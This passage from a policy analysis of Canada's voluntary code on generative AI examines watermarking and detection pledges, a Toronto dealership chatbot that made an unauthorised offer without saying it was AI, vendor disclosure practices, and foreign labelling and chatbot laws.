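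There is more evidence on the classifier, but little of it is independent. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 10,240 audio samples from eight voice-cloning systems and found that its accuracy barely changed with what the speaker was saying or with the speaker's gender, age or region. Resemble's chief executive is one of the paper's four authors. Voiceflow reports that Resemble's 99.5% accuracy figure for audio comes from an outside benchmark, and its figures for video (98.2%) and images (95.8%) from internal tests. When fakes are rare, even 99.5% accuracy would produce many false alarms.

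Resemble has delivered most of what the measure requires, but the code probably did not cause it. Three months before the code existed, Resemble AI's *AI Security* (June 2023) stated that the company tagged all voice content made in its app. The company markets its newer watermark mainly as a way to comply with European law, and mentions Canada's code only in a list of credentials. It released the free classifiers after signing, but they also advertise what is now its main product.

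### The White House scores

Cohere, IBM and Salesforce got full marks for watermarking in the best study of a similar pledge, but those marks mean almost nothing. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, four of them on watermarking and provenance. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately assigned all 480 scores. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

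The White House commitment on watermarking covers only audio and visual content. The researchers gave all four points by default to companies whose flagship models produce neither, including Cohere, IBM and Salesforce. The last column below shows scores recalculated without those four indicators.

| Company | Flagship model scored | Watermarking | All 30 indicators | Without the four on watermarking |
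|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Command R+ | 100% (by default) | 43% | 35% |
| IBM | Granite 3.0 | 100% (by default) | 53% | 46% |
| Salesforce | XGen | 100% (by default) | 50% | 42% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the 92% average for watermarking, the highest of any commitment, largely to companies that had nothing to mark. The eight companies that do make audio or visual models averaged about 84%. The paper has some inconsistencies elsewhere (its average for the security of model weights is 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results), but the overall scores for these three companies match its detailed tables.

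Canada's pledge is wider than the American one. The White House pledge calls for tools to identify a company's own content, but it does not require them to be free and does not cover text. Under the Canadian code, even a company whose public models write only text has promised a free way to detect their output.

Wang and colleagues did not look for text detectors, so their scores don't show whether Cohere or IBM offers one. Either company could cite ISED's own view that text watermarks are not ready. That is a fair reason not to promise a reliable tool, but a weaker one for not telling users what the company has tried. Both companies also let people download their models. As with Chatterbox, anyone running a downloaded model can change how it produces output, so neither company could ensure that all text from its models carried a watermark.

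The other signatories are harder to assess. ISED lists only their names and doesn't record which of them generate images, audio or video, or where the public can find their detectors. The study covers none of them, since the "Scale AI" it includes is an American company, not the signatory of the same name.

### Laws on marking and labelling

European law now requires much of what Canada made voluntary. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Those who deploy the systems must visibly label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* gives the August date without mentioning a grace period for systems already on the market.

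The EU also has a voluntary code on marking generated content. Once the Commission and the EU's AI Board approve it, companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the law, whereas Canada's code is not backed by a law.

ISED lists California, South Korea and China alongside the EU as places that require AI companies to help people identify generated content. California's law is closest to the Canadian measure because it includes a free detection tool. ISED cautions that most of these rules are recent and that little evidence exists yet on whether they help the public recognise AI content.

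In April 2026, Canada's House of Commons heritage committee called for mandatory labels on AI-generated content. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says* that the committee wants standardised labels that the public can see and understand, on digital platforms and in broadcasting, supported by metadata, watermarks or similar techniques. OpenMedia (2026), a digital rights group, made a similar proposal to ISED that September. It wanted visible and invisible marks and a standard set of icons, but called labelling "inadequate alone". ISED worries that labels may lead people to assume that unlabelled content is authentic.

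The government's bill is narrower than the committee's proposal. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would require regulated social media services to label synthetic images, video and audio that people are likely to take for real. It was not yet law when ISED described it in July 2026. The bill would not require the companies that build or deploy the generators to label anything. This could make labelling harder for the services, because they can label only what they recognise as synthetic or what users declare, and they can recognise it most easily when the developer has already marked the file.

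## Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Under the fourth transparency measure, managers must "clearly and prominently" identify as AI any system that people could mistake for a human. The measure can therefore apply to a bank, a phone company or a charity that has never trained a model.

This measure matters most for chatbots and voice agents that answer on behalf of a business. Someone who opens a chatbot to make a video almost certainly knows that it is AI, as ISED pointed out in its 2026 discussion paper, but a customer texting a company's support line may not. The measure will probably apply to more systems as chatbots become more fluent and easier to mistake for people. The code covers only generative systems, so it excludes older chatbots that pick from scripted replies, even those given a human name and photograph.

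### Quinn

A Toronto man's attempt to sell his car in May 2026 shows what can go wrong when people aren't told that they are dealing with AI. According to ISED, the car needed major repairs, and he decided to sell it back to the dealership where he had bought it. After he inquired online, the dealership texted him under the name "Quinn". Quinn offered him $27,162.79, said the dealership would consider his counteroffer of $28,500, and set a time to complete the sale.

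A sales consultant then phoned to withdraw the offer, explaining that Quinn was an AI chatbot and had made a mistake. The dealership would pay $20,000 at most. Nothing in Quinn's messages had indicated that it was a chatbot. The dealership honoured the original offer after the man took his story to the media.

A notice would not have corrected the price, but it would have given the customer a reason to check with staff before counting on the money. It would not have told him whether the dealership would honour Quinn's offer, because a customer can know he is texting with software without knowing whether it has the authority to buy a car. The code's measure requires only a blanket statement. ISED writes that such a statement may not be enough, and that people may also need to know what the system is for and how humans oversee it.

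The case is not evidence that anyone broke the code, because no car dealership is on the list of signatories and ISED names neither this dealership nor the chatbot's supplier.

### The guide for managers

In March 2025 the department published advice on how to carry out the measures that apply to managers, ISED's *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems*. It suggests four steps for this one:

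- Use standard ways of identifying AI in every kind of interaction, such as chat, email and phone, with consistent notices.
- Give users free, accessible information about what the system is and can do, including how the company develops, operates and maintains it.
- Consider whether a chatbot needs to use personal pronouns or attribute emotions and mental states to itself.
- Keep a record of which content AI generated, for example by adding standard tags to output when storing or distributing it.

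The third step deals with why people mistake software for a person. A chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry, I know how frustrating that is" can undo much of the effect of a notice at the top of the window. ISED leaves managers to decide whether such language is "required and appropriate for the use case" rather than advising against it, and a company that wants its chatbot to seem warm will probably decide that it is.

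Tags on stored output would mainly help after something has gone wrong. In a dispute like the one over Quinn, they would show which messages came from the software and which from staff. They would do little for the customer during the conversation unless he could see them.

ISED describes the guide as "not a checklist or a rigid set of steps" and says managers should adapt it to their own business and risks. A signatory could therefore skip all four steps and still argue that it had met the measure in some other way. The guide also has no model wording for a notice, and no advice on whether to show it before the first message or whether to repeat it in a long conversation.

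In its 2026 paper, ISED described the commitment in slightly stronger terms, writing that it includes "taking concrete steps to ensure that users are aware" that they are communicating with AI. This wording, which is not in the code, sets a more useful standard, because a sentence in a website's terms of service might identify a system as AI without making any customer aware of it.

### Ada and its clients

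Ada supplies customer service agents that its clients run under their own brands. Its public *Best practices* page on writing an agent's opening message tells clients to "clearly state that the conversation is with an AI Agent". The sample greeting introduces the agent as a virtual assistant and adds, "Please note you're chatting with an AI Agent." For phone calls, the page recommends a short greeting that makes the same disclosure. A client that followed this advice would meet the measure on any reasonable reading.

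But the advice is easy to miss. Ada puts it in a section on "compliance messaging", which it says many large clients choose to include. Of the fifteen or so greetings that the page recommends, only the one given with this advice mentions AI. The others are closer to "Hi Maria! I'm Ada, here to help with your account." Ada praises one of them because it "feels human". If a client copied almost any of these greetings, its customers would have to guess whether they were talking to a person, and the greetings that give the support team's opening hours might make them think they were.

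Disclosure is harder by email and on social media. According to Ada's *Greetings*, greetings do not work on either because the customer always writes first. By email, the agent can begin its reply with "Hello" and the customer's first name, which looks like a message from an employee. The client would have to put the AI notice elsewhere, such as in the body of the reply or the signature. Email is one of the three channels ISED named in its guide, and probably the one where people are most likely to assume a person wrote the message.

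What a customer reads therefore depends on the client, which raises the question of who the manager is. Ada's service terms make the client "solely responsible for all use" of the platform under its accounts. In its privacy policy, Ada describes the client as the data controller, the party that decides how to use personal information, and says that it processes customers' messages on the client's instructions. Ada's terms for voice service also make the client responsible for giving callers notice or getting their consent, though this applies to call data and recording rather than AI.

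These terms divide legal responsibility between Ada and its clients, but they do not settle Ada's role under the code, which is a promise Ada made to the government and the public. A company can process data on someone else's behalf under privacy law and still be a manager under the code. ISED wrote in the guide that managers may operate a system to provide a service "to other businesses or individuals", which describes Ada fairly well if it hosts and monitors the agents.

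The most sensible reading is that Ada and the client are both managers, and each should handle the part it controls. Ada cannot check every greeting, but it could put an AI notice in the default greeting and in every example, so that a client would have to remove it deliberately. Clients could still do so, and most of them have probably made no promise under the code.

ISED has known about this problem since the 2023 consultation, when stakeholders asked it to clarify where one organisation's responsibilities end and another's begin. It acknowledged in the guide that some organisations would not fit neatly into its categories, and in 2026 it asked the public who should be responsible for disclosure.

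Ada's advice is also weak evidence that the code changed anything. The page mentions neither the code nor any law, but it refers to compliance and to checking with the client's lawyers, which suggests that Ada wrote it with legal duties in mind. Canada has no general legal duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but several places where Ada's clients may do business have one.

### TELUS and CIBC

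Ada can say that its clients write the greetings. TELUS, a telecoms company, and CIBC, a bank, deal with the public directly, so each would be the manager of any customer service agent it runs. TELUS Digital, which signed separately, handles customer service for other businesses, so it could be unclear there, as it is at Ada, who must give the notice.

CIBC's statement on joining the code does not show whether the measure applies to the bank. In the Government of Canada's announcement, Dave Gillespie, an executive vice-president, said CIBC was using generative AI tools "thoughtfully across our bank" to help deliver its client-focused strategy. This could mean a chatbot that customers might mistake for a person, or software that summarises documents for staff, which nobody would mistake for one. TELUS's inclusion in the list of signatories gives even less indication of whether the measure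 applies.

Whether TELUS and CIBC tell customers that they are dealing with AI depends on what a customer sees or hears at the start of a chat or call, and whether the notice remains clear after a transfer between the software and an employee. A signature or a general statement about responsible AI cannot show either. It would be wrong to credit the companies with disclosure because they signed the code, or to conclude that they leave customers uninformed.

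CFDIR's *Operationalizing the Gen-AI Voluntary Code of Conduct for Canadian Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2024) offers guidance to operators of essential services. It came from a working group of the Canadian Forum for Digital Infrastructure Resilience, whose members included two signatories, BlackBerry and IBM. The guidance advises operators to make sure that people who use an AI system's output know that AI was involved. This advice suits an engineer reading an automated report better than a customer disputing a bill with a chatbot, and the guidance doesn't suggest a notice for the public.

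### Vague labels

ISED found that most companies across the market give customers some indication that a chatbot or voice assistant is AI, but that these disclosures "can be inconsistent or unclear". Some companies say plainly that a system is AI-powered. Others use vaguer terms such as "virtual assistant" or "built-in intelligence", or rely on the system's name to suggest that it is AI. ISED did not report how many companies it looked at or how common each practice was, so its finding is an informed impression rather than a measurement. It also did not distinguish signatories from other companies.

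"Virtual assistant" is a poor label under the code, which calls for identification "as AI systems", because the term can also mean a human who does office work remotely. Ada's sample greeting avoids the problem by using "virtual assistant" and then a plain term for AI.

Some companies advertise their use of AI because they think it gives them an edge, according to ISED. Others have a reason to keep quiet about it, because their customers expect more privacy and might object. If that is right, a voluntary measure will work best where customers are least likely to object to AI.

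There is much less evidence on whether a notice changes what people do. ISED argues that a notice helps customers put what they are told in context, but also warns of "disclosure fatigue", in which people see so many notices that they stop noticing them. Both effects are plausible, but ISED gives no figures for either, and it writes that the practical effects of foreign disclosure laws "remain to be seen". A direct test would give two groups of customers the same chatbot, show a plain notice to only one group, and compare how often each checked an answer or asked to speak to a person. Without such results, the case for notices rests mainly on the view that people are entitled to know, which is a good reason but does not show that a notice protects them.

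### How far disclosure should go

Critics have wanted different changes to the measure. Baldridge and Sandhu thought it did not go far enough, because under the code users learn that they are dealing with AI but get no way to opt out. This criticism is fair. ISED's guide presents disclosure as a way to promote "user choice", but a customer who learns that she is talking to software and cannot reach a person has little choice except to hang up. An opt-out would also cost far more than a notice. A company would have to keep enough staff to serve everyone who declined the chatbot, and it may have bought the chatbot to save on staff.

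CBA National's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026) summarises the recommendations that the Canadian Bar Association, which represents lawyers, made to ISED. The association wants Canadians to know when they are dealing with AI rather than a person, above all in medical, financial, legal, employment and public service settings, which would include a bank's chatbot. It also wants extra protection for minors and vulnerable people. It opposes labelling every use of AI and favours rules in proportion to risk, but its objection is mostly about content, such as an article that someone wrote with AI's help.

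Disclosure fatigue is also a weak argument against this measure. ISED raised it alongside the example of AI in back-office processes that barely affect anyone. Constant notices would be a nuisance there, but the code does not call for them. One plain sentence at the start of a conversation costs a business almost nothing, and it appears only where someone might otherwise be misled.

The more serious gap concerns people who never talk to the system. The measure does not apply to software that screens job applications, however much depends on the result, because applicants never interact with it and so cannot mistake it for a human. Some people argued, to ISED's officials or elsewhere, that disclosure should depend on the stakes rather than the risk of deception. Others prefer separate rules for each sector. Ontario already requires provincially regulated employers to disclose their use of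 AI in hiring. Bill C-36, the federal government's privacy bill, would require more openness about automated systems that use personal information to make significant decisions. Geist expects little improvement from it before 2030.

### Laws on chatbots

Several foreign laws now require what the code made voluntary, and they differ mainly in whom they bind. The table follows ISED's summaries.

| Rule | Who must act | What it covers | Status |
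|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's code | Managers that have signed | Generative systems that people could mistake for humans | Voluntary |
| Bill C-34 | Chatbot services | Harmful behaviour, including deceptively posing as a human | Bill |
| EU AI Act | Providers | Systems meant to interact directly with people, unless the AI is obvious | Law |
| California and New York | Operators | Companion chatbots | Law |
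| Colorado and Maine | Developers or deployers | AI systems that interact with consumers | Law |
| Utah | Suppliers | Mental health chatbots, and chatbots that deal with consumers | Law |

The European duty has applied since August 2, 2026 (Global News, *Europe’s new AI transparency rules are in effect. Should Canada copy them?*, 2026). It falls on the provider, which must design the system so that users learn they are dealing with AI. Such a duty would largely solve the problem of Ada and its clients, because a company that supplies chatbots to hundreds of businesses could build the notice in once. The Canadian code puts no such duty on a developer that does not also run the system.

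According to ISED, Bill C-34 aims to reduce the risk of harmful behaviour by chatbots, including deceptively posing as a human or as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional. It also covers chatbots that encourage emotional dependency or promote self-harm, violence or suicide. In these respects it goes further than a duty to inform, since a companion chatbot could disclose that it is AI and still make a lonely teenager dependent on it.

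The European rule is clearer for ordinary customer service. Quinn dealt directly with a customer who had no obvious way to tell that it was AI, so in Europe its provider would have had to make sure he was told. Under Bill C-34, any duty to tell him would depend on whether the rules cover a car dealership's chatbot, and whether using a human name without disclosing that it is AI counts as "deceptively posing".
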